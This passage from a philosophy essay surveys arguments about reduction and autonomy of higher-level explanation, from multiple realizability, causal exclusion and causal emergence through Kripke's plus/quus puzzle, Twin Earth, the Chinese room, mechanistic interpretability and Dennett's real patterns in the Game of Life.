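Fodor presented these as reasons to expect reduction to fail, not as proof, because how many physical forms a psychological state takes is an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, some reductionists now question whether multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor supposed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, for example, objected in 1999 that philosophers classify mental states more coarsely than brain states. If we count what an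 octopus feels and what a human feels as the same state, "pain", we shouldn't treat every difference between their nervous systems as a difference in kind.

### Is pain like jade?

Jaegwon Kim granted that pain takes different physical forms but thought that this hurts the defenders of autonomy more than it helps them. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, supposes that pain goes with neural state H in humans, R in reptiles and M in Martians. One could then say that pain is the state of being in H, R or M. Putnam had dismissed this idea without giving a reason, while Fodor had rejected it on the grounds that a mixed list is not a kind. Kim accepted Fodor's reason but used it against him.

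Block argues that a scientific kind should allow us to learn about new cases from old ones, and that mixed lists such as "arthritis or lupus" don't. The word "jade", for example, covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we tested many pieces of jade and found them all green, but every piece turned out to be jadeite, we would have learned almost nothing about the colour of nephrite, so we wouldn't have confirmed a law that jade is green. Similarly, 50,000 people with arthritis whom ibuprofen helped are also people with "arthritis or lupus", but their records give us no reason to expect that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.

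We supposed that the laws of nature guarantee that pain occurs exactly when H or R or M does. So Kim thought that either pain and "H or R or M" are both kinds, or neither is. If both are kinds, the bridge law links a kind to a kind, and Fodor's objection to reduction no longer applies. If neither is, there is no general science of pain, only sciences of human pain, reptile pain and so on, each of which can be reduced separately. Kim preferred the second option.

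Fodor answered that the list for jade is closed, because only jadeite and nephrite could ever count as jade, while the list for pain is open, because creatures made of silicon might feel pain even if none exist. Block thinks this makes matters worse for Fodor, since an open list is an even poorer basis for predictions. Fodor had a better reply in a 1997 follow-up to the 1974 paper. He argued that we discover by trying whether a property allows us to learn from samples, and that psychological generalizations may turn out to carry over between very different physical systems even though "jade is green" doesn't. He admitted that he had no idea why unlike mechanisms would obey the same law.

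Block gives at least part of an answer with what he calls the Disney Principle, which says that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that does a given job. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Evolution, learning and deliberate design then push different systems towards similar solutions within those limits. An eye, for instance, needs a transparent part facing the world, whatever its evolutionary history. So the possible pains or eyes won't be a random assortment, and we can expect some generalizations to hold across them.

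Some psychological regularities should hold across creatures that are built differently, but others won't. Block gives an example of each. The psychologist Roger Shepard showed that animals and people who learn a response to one stimulus extend it to other stimuli with a probability that falls off roughly exponentially as the stimuli become less similar. The same curve fits pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code, and we would expect it in any well-designed learner. Block's other example is that American pilots in unpressurized planes during the Second World War felt pain from old dental work, because their sinuses expanded and stimulated nearby tissue. This is presumably an accident of human wiring. Block therefore answers "Yes and no, to various degrees" to the question of whether pain is a kind.

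This seems the best reply to Kim, and it applies well to understanding addition. We might expect any learner that works in columns, whether it has neurons or transistors, to make more mistakes on sums with many carries, but we wouldn't expect alcohol to impair all such learners. Kim's argument assumes that for each property we either can or can't learn from samples, when the answer usually depends on what we are trying to learn about it.

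Sober argues that if physics explains why Gresham's law holds for wampum, for coins and for cheques, then it has explained every case. He doesn't see why we should call the law unexplained just because the complete explanation contains a lot of "or"s. Block agrees that this is a reduction in a perfectly good sense of the word.

But such an explanation would show only that wampum, coins and cheques all follow Gresham's law, not why they have this in common, and a reader might well think it a remarkable coincidence. An economist can explain that in each case people may settle a debt with either of two kinds of money, and they would rather keep the kind they value more. That explanation is about people's choices, and it doesn't mention what the money consists of.

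### If the physical state is enough

Another of Kim's arguments, the exclusion argument, threatens autonomy even if pain is a perfectly good kind. Suppose that Jones feels a pain and winces, and that the pain depends on a physical state, activity in Jones's C-fibres.

1. Being in pain is a different property from having active C-fibres. (Defenders of autonomy say this because other creatures can have the one without the other.)
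2. The wince is a physical event, and any physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is sufficient for it. In this case the C-fibre activity is sufficient.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim's heart at the same moment.
4. Winces don't have two independent causes in this way.
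5. Therefore Jones's pain, as something distinct from the C-fibre activity, doesn't cause the wince.

Kim's own solution was to reject the first premise. If human pain is C-fibre activity, then it causes whatever the C-fibre activity causes. People who think pain is a distinct, multiply realized property can't say this. They seem forced to say that pains never make anyone wince, which is hard to believe and would leave psychologists with very little to study.

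The argument may prove too much. If the physical state is always the whole cause, then genes, prices and hurricanes cause nothing either. Critics such as Block say that causal powers would then "drain away" to the lowest level of physics, and if there is no lowest level, nothing would cause anything. Kim replied that the argument applies only to two properties of the same thing, such as Jones's pain and Jones's neural state. A ten-kilogram table has effects on the floor that none of its particles has, so the argument doesn't take away the table's causal powers. But it still applies to Jones's pain, because the pain and the neural state both belong to Jones.

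### Causes of the right size

The usual answer is an example that the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Somebody shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so Kim's third premise implies that its being red did nothing. But Sophie would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so the redness mattered and the particular shade made no difference.

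Yablo proposes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything that matters to the effect and leaving out what doesn't. If a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle, "scarlet" is too specific to be the proportional cause and "coloured" is too general. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, describe a proportional cause as the coarsest description that makes any further detail irrelevant to the effect. Once we know that the triangle is red, learning that it is scarlet doesn't help us predict the peck.

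The same applies to a pocket calculator. If an input wire at 3.1 volts makes a logic gate's output high, 2.9 volts would have done so too. The exact voltage is therefore too specific, and the proportional cause is that the input was high.

James Woodward's theory of causation leads to a similar conclusion. For Woodward, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. An engineer can change the output by switching the wire from high to low, but not by moving it from 3.1 to 2.9 volts. Pain is harder to test this way. To find out whether a drug works, we vary the drug and keep other possible causes fixed. We can't remove Jones's pain while keeping Jones's neural state fixed, because the pain depends on that state.

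Sober points out the same difficulty in Putnam's example. It makes no sense to ask what would have happened if the peg had been a different size but all its particles had stayed exactly where they were. On the standard logic for such "what if" statements, it is true both that the peg would still have gone through only the square hole and that it wouldn't have. Woodward responds that we should hold fixed only rival causes, and that a state on which the pain itself depends isn't a rival. This is reasonable, though a follower of Kim will object that whether the pain and that state are rivals is the point in dispute.

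Christian List and Peter Menzies made the disagreement with Kim more exact in 2009 by defining a cause as a difference-maker, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and doesn't when it is absent. Suppose that if Jones's C-fibres had fired in a slightly different pattern, Jones would still have been in pain and would still have winced. Then the pain was a difference-maker for the wince, but the exact pattern was not. In such cases the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one as a cause, the reverse of what Kim argued. If a slightly different pattern would have left Jones in pain but prevented the wince, both the pain and the pattern can count as causes.

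The proportionality answer removes a premise of the exclusion argument, but only by changing the meaning of "cause". The premise is that an effect with a sufficient cause has no other cause. If causes are difference-makers, the pigeon is a counterexample. But Kim thought of causes as things that *produce* their effects, and in that sense the pigeon doesn't refute the premise. Light from a scarlet surface reaches the pigeon's eye and starts the chain of events that ends in a peck, and the redness adds nothing to that process.

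The change is reasonable. By comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, a medical trial can show that the drug makes a difference to recovery long before anyone knows how it works. If psychologists can show in the same sense that pains make a difference to behaviour, they have the kind of cause that their explanations need. Kim can then conclude only that pains don't supply any push beyond what neurons supply, which a physicalist should have accepted from the start.

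But proportionality doesn't show that the right cause must be a higher-level one. The list "scarlet or crimson or vermilion", continued through every shade of red, fits the pigeon's behaviour as well as "red" does, because it covers the same cases. So a reductionist who is willing to use long lists can accept everything Yablo says about the pigeon and still cite a lower-level cause.

### Measuring causation at two levels

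In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2017) tries to settle the matter with a measure called effective information. To calculate it, one imagines setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and seeing what state comes next. Effective information is the average number of bits we learn about the next state from knowing the first. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Hoel claims that a coarser description sometimes scores higher than the complete lower-level description. He calls this causal emergence.

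A system with four states, A, B, C and D, is enough to show this. If the system is in A, B or C, its next state is A, B or C, with a probability of 1/3 each. If it is in D, it stays in D.

Set the system to each of the four states a quarter of the time. The next state is then also equally likely to be any of the four, so without further information our uncertainty about it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If we know that the system started in D, no uncertainty remains. If we know that it started in A, B or C, there are three equally likely outcomes, and our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This happens three-quarters of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore

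2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

If we treat A, B and C as a single state, X, then X always leads to X, and D always leads to D. If we set the system to each of these two states half the time, our uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the present state removes all of it. The effective information of this coarser description is therefore 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than that of the finer one.

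This result doesn't depend on randomness. Hoel gives a deterministic example with the same scores, in which three states all lead to the first of the three and the fourth leads to itself. The lower-level description scores badly in this example because several causes have the same effect.

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objects that the comparison isn't fair. (The title is a joke, and most of the post argues against Hoel.) Setting the system to A, B, C and D equally often means that it starts in X three-quarters of the time. Setting it to X and D equally often means that it starts in X only half the time. So the two scores come from two different sets of interventions. If we use the same set for both descriptions, the advantage disappears:

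| How often we choose each starting state | Four separate states | A, B and C grouped |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| X and D equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. Aaronson adds that the coarser description could never do better in a fair comparison, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

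In *A Primer on Causal Emergence*, Hoel replies that matching the interventions would be absurd in practice. To measure the effect of a light switch on a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each. Nobody does this, and doctors who randomize treatments don't randomize the positions of atoms. This is a fair account of how people do experiments, but it implies that the extra 0.19 bits result from choosing different experiments for the two levels, which a reductionist can accept.

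Eberhardt and Lee also object that Hoel's method can group states with quite different effects. They compare such groups to "total cholesterol". If one kind of cholesterol harms the heart and another protects it, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind we raise. In one of their three-state examples, the system has a 70% chance of staying in the first state but a 40% chance of moving there from the second. The method still merges the two states, because this raises the score from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. Our four-state system doesn't have this problem, since A, B and C all behave identically.

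In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revised the theory, partly in response to these criticisms, and stopped counting bits. One version of the new measure combines how reliably each state leads to a particular next state with how far different states lead to different ones, giving a score between 0 and 1. The revised theory also divides the credit among several levels instead of giving it all to one. The four-state description of our system scores 0.41. Grouping A with B raises this to 0.58, and adding C to the group raises it to 1. Hoel would say that each step adds something to the causal workings of the system, and that the lowest level keeps its own share. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extended the approach to systems with many levels, and the revised theory appeared in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026.

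Hoel recommends choosing the states at each level equally often but says that the new measure can find emergence without this assumption. It does so in our example, where choosing A, B, C and D equally often and using the same interventions for the grouped description gives a score of 0.41 for the finer description and 0.81 for the coarser one.

The grouped description scores higher only because this version of the score divides the number of bits from before by the largest number possible for that many states. Both descriptions give 0.81 bits, but the maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. In effect, we score the four-state description on predicting which of A, B and C will come next, which is impossible, and the grouped description only on predicting whether one of them will. Someone who used the four-state description to make that easier prediction would be right every time.

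Hoel's measure is useful because it finds the groupings that leave out unpredictable or irrelevant detail, much as "red" leaves out the shade. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concluded that the original version supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can learn from our interventions. The revised version doesn't clearly change this. Hoel accepts that there is no emergence if every lower-level state leads with certainty to its own unique next state, and a complete physics of the universe might be like that. He answers that a model of the whole universe would leave nobody outside it to intervene, so the notion of causation wouldn't apply there anyway.

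## The case that meaning and understanding lie outside any inner mechanism

Some philosophers think that someone could know everything about the inside of a brain or a machine, from its particles up to the procedures it carries out, and still not know what its states mean or whether it understands anything. They disagree with defenders of autonomy, who mostly assume that the facts about a pupil's mind are somewhere in the pupil, even if neuroscience has the wrong vocabulary for them.

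### Plus and quus

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (For everybody there is some number they have never reached, and Kripke picks a small one for convenience.) Jones now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic objects that, given what Jones has always meant by "+", the right answer is 5. According to the sceptic, Jones never meant plus. Jones meant quus:

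- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 in all other cases

Every sum Jones has done, including 2 + 2 = 4 and 55 + 55 = 110, is right whether "+" means plus or quus. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest Jones means quus, but if the suggestion is false, some fact about Jones ought to make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic allows Jones perfect knowledge of Jones's own behaviour and states of mind. So the puzzle is about what it is for Jones to mean plus, and it would remain even if we could find out any fact about Jones.

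Jones might appeal to a rule learned at school, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic can reply that by "count" Jones meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. A second rule for interpreting "count" would need a third to interpret it, and so on.

A more promising answer is that Jones was disposed to say 125 even before anybody asked. A physiologist could describe this disposition without mentioning meaning, so we would have a reduction. Kripke objected that Jones's dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before reading to the end of them, so Jones isn't disposed to give any answer to sums that include them. Jones's dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a version of quus that differs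 from addition only for those numbers. An eight-digit pocket calculator raises the same problem, since it shows an error message for 99,999,999 + 1. Judged only by what it would do, it computes a function that equals the sum up to eight digits and "error" after that, but we say that it adds because we know what people made it for.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith, an example in the same encyclopedia entry, always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function fits Smith's dispositions, 28 is correct, and nobody could consistently make the same mistake. Kripke thought this showed what is wrong with the whole approach, since a disposition determines what Jones *will* answer, but if Jones means plus, Jones *should* answer 125.

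In reply to the point about long numbers, Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is disposed to give the sum of enormous numbers in the same sense. But Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without changing first, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that, Jones could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't credit Jones with that ability now.

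To allow for mistakes, Jared Warren's 2020 proposal counts only the answers that Jones gives when clear-headed, and requires the proportion of wrong ones to shrink towards zero as Jones does more sums. This deals well with mistakes due to drink or tiredness, but is less help with Smith, who forgets to carry even when wide awake. David Lewis argued instead that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means doing something different. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of sameness or naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

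Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we stop looking for a fact about Jones. He proposed that we are entitled to say Jones means plus if Jones's answers agree often enough with those of other people who add. Barry Stroud and John McDowell think instead that the sceptic's demand is misguided. Stroud argues that nobody can explain meaning "from outside", to someone who doesn't already take people to mean things. On this view, Jones really does mean plus, and we can't say in more basic terms what that consists in. Kripke considered a similar view and called it desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning plus completely mysterious.

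### A rule for catching hoverflies

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks to biology for the missing "should". A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. Hearts are for pumping, since they exist today only because earlier hearts pumped. Hearts also make noise, but that isn't why they spread, so a silent heart that pumped well wouldn't be defective.

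Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which darts after anything that might be a female. It turns to intercept the target rather than flying straight at it. The turn equals the angle of the target's image on the fly's retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180°. If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The rule works because female hoverflies are all about the same size and cruise at about the same speed, 8 metres per second.

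The "quoverfly" rule is the same, except that the fly should stay where it is if the image moves clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Suppose that no male has ever seen a female whose image moved that way. Then both rules fit every successful chase in history. Millikan answers that the extra clause does nothing to explain why those chases succeeded, just as a red fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm because of the fur, not the colour. The mechanism is therefore for following the simpler rule. Even if all hoverflies had a blind spot for images at those speeds and were *disposed* to follow the quoverfly rule, a fly that stayed still would be failing to do what its mechanism is for.

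People didn't evolve to do arithmetic, so Millikan also needs an account of learned rules. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid the taste of soap from then on. It may be the first rat ever to do so, but it inherited a mechanism for avoiding whatever it ate before an illness, so avoiding soap is now one of its biological purposes. Millikan thinks people have much more general mechanisms for forming concepts, which give us the purpose of adding in the same way when we are taught arithmetic.

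Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what these mechanisms are, which is a large gap in her account. The sceptic will ask why the mechanisms' function is to learn plus rather than quus from a few hundred examples. Millikan can repeat that the extra clause in the definition of quus explains nothing, but this assumes a natural difference between simple properties and artificial ones with odd exceptions. She admits this assumption, which is close to the one that Boghossian questioned in Lewis.

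Even so, Millikan uses only biology to show how a creature can make a mistake, which a list of dispositions can't do. Her reply also makes a concession, since according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she and Kripke agree that we mean plus for "external" reasons. If she is right, a scientist who knew everything about Jones's brain today, but nothing about how brains like it came about, couldn't tell what Jones means.

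### Rationality and strict laws

A functional reduction of understanding addition describes its role partly in terms of other mental states, such as wanting and knowing. Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), argued that the same holds for any belief. Someone who believes there is life on Mars may say "Yes" when asked, but only if they understand English, notice the question and intend to answer it. In this view, which philosophers call holism, beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only with the help of further beliefs and desires, "without limit".

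Holism by itself doesn't prevent a reduction, since measurements of length are holistic too. If rod A seems longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we conclude that something went wrong, because we can't assign lengths at all unless "longer than" works consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson himself acknowledged that all systems of measurement are holistic. But he thought mental descriptions have to fit together by a special standard, rationality. To interpret people, we look for beliefs and desires that make them reasonably rational, and we revise our earlier interpretations if new evidence suggests a more sensible one. Rationality is never a reason for physicists to revise their description of a neuron. Davidson inferred that no strict law, meaning one without exceptions, can link mental descriptions to physical ones.

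He then used this lack of laws to argue that mental events are physical:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. A decision to scratch one's head, for example, makes an arm rise.
2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law describes events in mental terms.
4. So the law that covers the decision and the arm must describe both of them in physical terms.
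5. So the decision has a physical description, and is therefore a physical event.

Davidson called this position anomalous monism. "Anomalous" means that mental events, described as mental, don't fall under strict laws, and "monism" means there is only one kind of thing. The position accepts the composition claim, and Davidson added that the mental supervenes on the physical. But anomalous monism rules out exact bridge laws. Fodor had doubted that such laws exist because a mental state can take many physical forms, but Davidson's argument would apply even if everybody had the same kind of brain.

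The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* describes an imaginary "cerebroscope" that reads brain states. In the example, every subject who has been in a certain brain state has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. Then someone turns up in that state who couldn't reasonably believe this, given their other beliefs. Davidson needs us to say that this person lacks the belief, so that the correlation breaks down. But people believe plenty of things that conflict with their other beliefs, so we could instead accept the cerebroscope's reading and say that this person does believe rhubarb is nourishing.

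Davidson could lower the standard and require only the minimum rationality that anything with a mind must have. Perhaps we never credit anyone with less. But then a physical system might meet the standard too. The philosopher Brian Loar listed fifteen such constraints, one of which is that a person who believes "neither *p* nor *q*" doesn't also believe *p*. He argued that the causal relations between physical states could mirror them all.

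This is a good objection, and Davidson himself had said that he couldn't offer a proof. His conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. Few laws in biology are strict either, and we saw that the bridge law for temperature holds only under certain conditions. Davidson would answer that we can correct the gas law by adding more physics, such as the size of the molecules, while nobody could correct a rough law about brains and beliefs without leaving one vocabulary for the other. He may be right, but he also accepted that such rough laws can give us good reason to expect the next case to be like the last, and a neuroscientist may not need anything stricter.

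### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different liquid instead of H₂O. The liquid has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, but it tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, a man on Earth called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Both use the word "water", but Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ.

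Putnam holds that the word "water" did not cover XYZ in 1750, even though Oscar would have called XYZ "water". He argues that when people point to a glass and say "this is water", they intend the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and that scientists have to discover which liquids are the same. So Oscar would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

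Oscar and his counterpart can't be exact duplicates, because a human body is mostly water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech and said his concepts of the two trees were the same, yet he still meant elms when he said "elm". On a planet where everyone else uses the two words the other way round, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

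Some philosophers respond by dividing content in two. Oscar and his counterpart share a "narrow" content, which psychologists can study without knowing chemistry and which explains why both go to the well when they are thirsty. But narrow content has proved hard to specify. If we try "the clear liquid that falls as rain", the word "rain" has the same problem as "water".

The other response is to include the surroundings in the reduction. Fred Dretske began with information, in the sense that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. But if an internal state meant "cow" because it occurred only when a cow was present, it could never be wrong. If a horse on a dark night sometimes triggers the state, the state carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse on a dark night. To allow for error, Dretske later brought in function, as Millikan did. The state means "cow" if learning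 gave it its present role in controlling behaviour *because* it indicated cows. On either theory, Oscar and his counterpart mean different things because H₂O played a part in one history and XYZ in the other.

On these theories, what a person thinks doesn't depend only on the person's present state. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy. But it has no history, so on Millikan's theory its states have no functions and no content, and it doesn't understand anything it says. Davidson also denied that it had thoughts, though for different reasons. Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts.

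If content depends on things outside the head, it is also harder to see how it could affect what anyone does. Dretske pointed out that a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with it. Similarly, Oscar and his counterpart lift their cups with the same movements, whatever their thoughts are about. Dretske answered that content explains why a brain came to be wired so that a certain state causes a certain movement. On this account, content helps explain behaviour through the mechanism's history, but does not act each time the mechanism runs.

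### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so he follows the rules by matching symbols by their shapes alone. People outside pass in more symbols, and he passes others back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and that the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

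According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

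But Searle's response assumes that he must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Much goes on in his brain that he knows nothing about, so the assumption needs an argument. The story also makes the work sound much easier than it would be. If the program needed a trillion multiplications for each word, somebody who did one every second would take more than 30,000 years to produce a single word. Intuitions about such a system are hard to trust. The systems reply shows that Searle hasn't proved that the system lacks understanding, though it doesn't prove that the system understands.

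Searle also differs from the other philosophers here in thinking that an inner mechanism produces understanding. He held that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, and that anything else that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's. So the Chinese room is an argument against reducing understanding to a program, but not against reducing it to biology.

Gilbert Ryle and Wittgenstein would have objected to looking for understanding inside the room. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle describes a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. Ryle thought people make the same kind of mistake when they look for understanding behind everything an intelligent person can do. Wittgenstein describes a pupil watching someone write out a series of numbers who suddenly exclaims, "Now I can go on!" A formula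 may have occurred to the pupil, but a formula can also occur to someone who has no idea how to use it, so having it in mind can't be what understanding is. We judge whether the pupil understands by whether the pupil does go on, and in what circumstances.

This gives a simple explanation of why Searle in the room doesn't understand Chinese. People who understand Chinese can do much more than exchange written symbols. For instance, they can pass the salt when asked, or say what a sentence means in another language they know.

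Two systems can do the same things in very different ways, which is a problem for the view that understanding is an ability. Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every possible hour-long conversation. It would converse as well as anyone for an hour by looking up each reply, and hardly anybody would say that it understood. One could answer that the machine's ability is limited, because it has no replies stored for the second hour. That seems right, but the machine fails at that point and a person doesn't because of how each of them works. So even if understanding is an ability, we need to know the mechanism to predict how far the ability extends.

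### Kings, training data and networks

*Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related case against trying to understand AI models through their parts. The essay argues that it would be perverse to try to understand a king through his molecules when the conflict between farmers and bandits is what explains kings. Training on text leaves traces of kings in a network, but according to the essay, there is no reason to expect these traces to gather in one place, so studying weights and activations is "pretty doomed".

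The point about kings is correct, and it resembles Deutsch's point about the copper atom in Churchill's statue. We shouldn't expect to find in a network's weights why there are kings, beyond what the network has learned from its training text. But interpretability researchers usually want to know how the network produces its answers about kings, and the weights are a sensible place to look for that.

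In the comments, several readers disputed the separate claim about scattered traces. Neuroscientists learn about brains even though few things happen in a single cell, and traces spread over many neurons may still line up along one direction. One commenter also expected some concentration. Many different inferences depend on whether a text is about a king, so training should favour one feature they can all use over many incomplete copies. Only experiments on trained networks can show how often this happens. The essay's author replied that any such features would correspond to words and text, not to reality.

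Twin Earth helps to show what is right in this reply. Suppose the books of 1750 on the two planets are identical, letter for letter, and engineers train one network on each set of books. If both networks start from the same random settings and are trained in the same way, they will end up with the same weights. Yet if the networks' words mean anything, Putnam's argument implies that one network's "water" refers to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. No one could tell which is which by examining the weights. Researchers who want to know what a feature stands for already look outside the network, at the texts that activate the feature. They don't need to look outside the network to find out whether it adds by carrying or by looking up stored sums.

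All four arguments are compatible with the composition claim, and Davidson's supports it. They also allow mechanistic explanations of what a system can do, such as how Jones arrives at 125 and why Smith arrives at 28. But if Kripke and Putnam are right, nobody can reduce meaning to the present inner state of a brain or a network. A reduction that also includes history and surroundings, as Millikan's does, fits Twin Earth and has a fair answer to the sceptic about plus. It needs neither the strict laws that Davidson ruled out nor the claim that running a program is enough for understanding, which is all that Searle's argument denies. However, it is only an outline for anything as complicated as human arithmetic, and anyone who accepts it must also accept what it implies about Swampman.

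## The view that higher-level notions are patterns in lower-level facts

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position between the view that beliefs exist and should turn up somewhere in the brain and the view that they are a fiction. Philosophers who argue about beliefs tend to assume that these are the only two options. Dennett compared a belief to an object's centre of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting a lorry open, but an engineer who knows where it is can predict whether the lorry will tip over on a bend. Being well defined isn't enough to make a notion worth having. Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is an equally exact point, but it doesn't help anyone predict anything.

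In Dennett's view, useful notions pick out patterns in lower-level facts. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing it item by item, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with each row alternating ten black dots and ten white ones to form five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the alternation takes far fewer, and it still saves bits if some dots have the wrong colour and we list those separately. With enough wrong dots, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description saves nothing.

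### A glider in the Game of Life

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. The whole physics of this world is one rule, which every cell follows at each tick of a clock. If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off.

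Here is what the rule does to a shape called a glider (# means on):

```
Tick 0    Tick 1    Tick 2    Tick 3    Tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At tick 0, for example, the cell at the top has only one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The first cell in the second row has three, so it comes on. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down. It is natural to say that the glider has moved, although the cells stay in place and only switch on and off.

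Now suppose that a glider is alone on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Describing one frame cell by cell takes 10,000 bits. If we already know that the frame contains one glider and nothing else, we need to say only three things about it:

- where it is, which takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits
- which of its four phases it is in, which takes 2 bits
- which of the four diagonal directions it is heading in, which takes another 2 bits

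That makes about 17 bits. Part of the saving arises because the grid is nearly empty, since a list of the five cells that are on would take only about 60 bits. Someone who didn't know what to expect would need a few more bits to pick out "glider" from a catalogue of shapes.

The saving is much larger when we make predictions. To work out cell by cell what the grid will look like after 200 ticks, we have to apply the rule 2 million times, counting eight neighbours each time. If we know that a glider near the top left corner is heading down and to the right, we can get the same answer by dividing 200 by 4, which puts the glider 50 cells further right and 50 further down.

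The short method fails when something gets in the way. Suppose that the cell in the bottom right corner of the diagram is also on at tick 0. By tick 1 that cell is off, but two cells next to it that should have stayed off are on. By tick 4 the glider is gone and there is only a ring of seven cells. Someone could have predicted the ring by following the rule, but not from the generalization that "gliders move one cell diagonally every four ticks". Generalizations about gliders therefore need a proviso such as "provided nothing encroaches", much as Fodor said that the laws of psychology and economics have exceptions. Some collisions are also regular. For instance, a shape called an eater destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself.

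### Beliefs and the intentional stance

One can in principle build a computer out of gliders, eaters and similar parts, and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a computer of this kind that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

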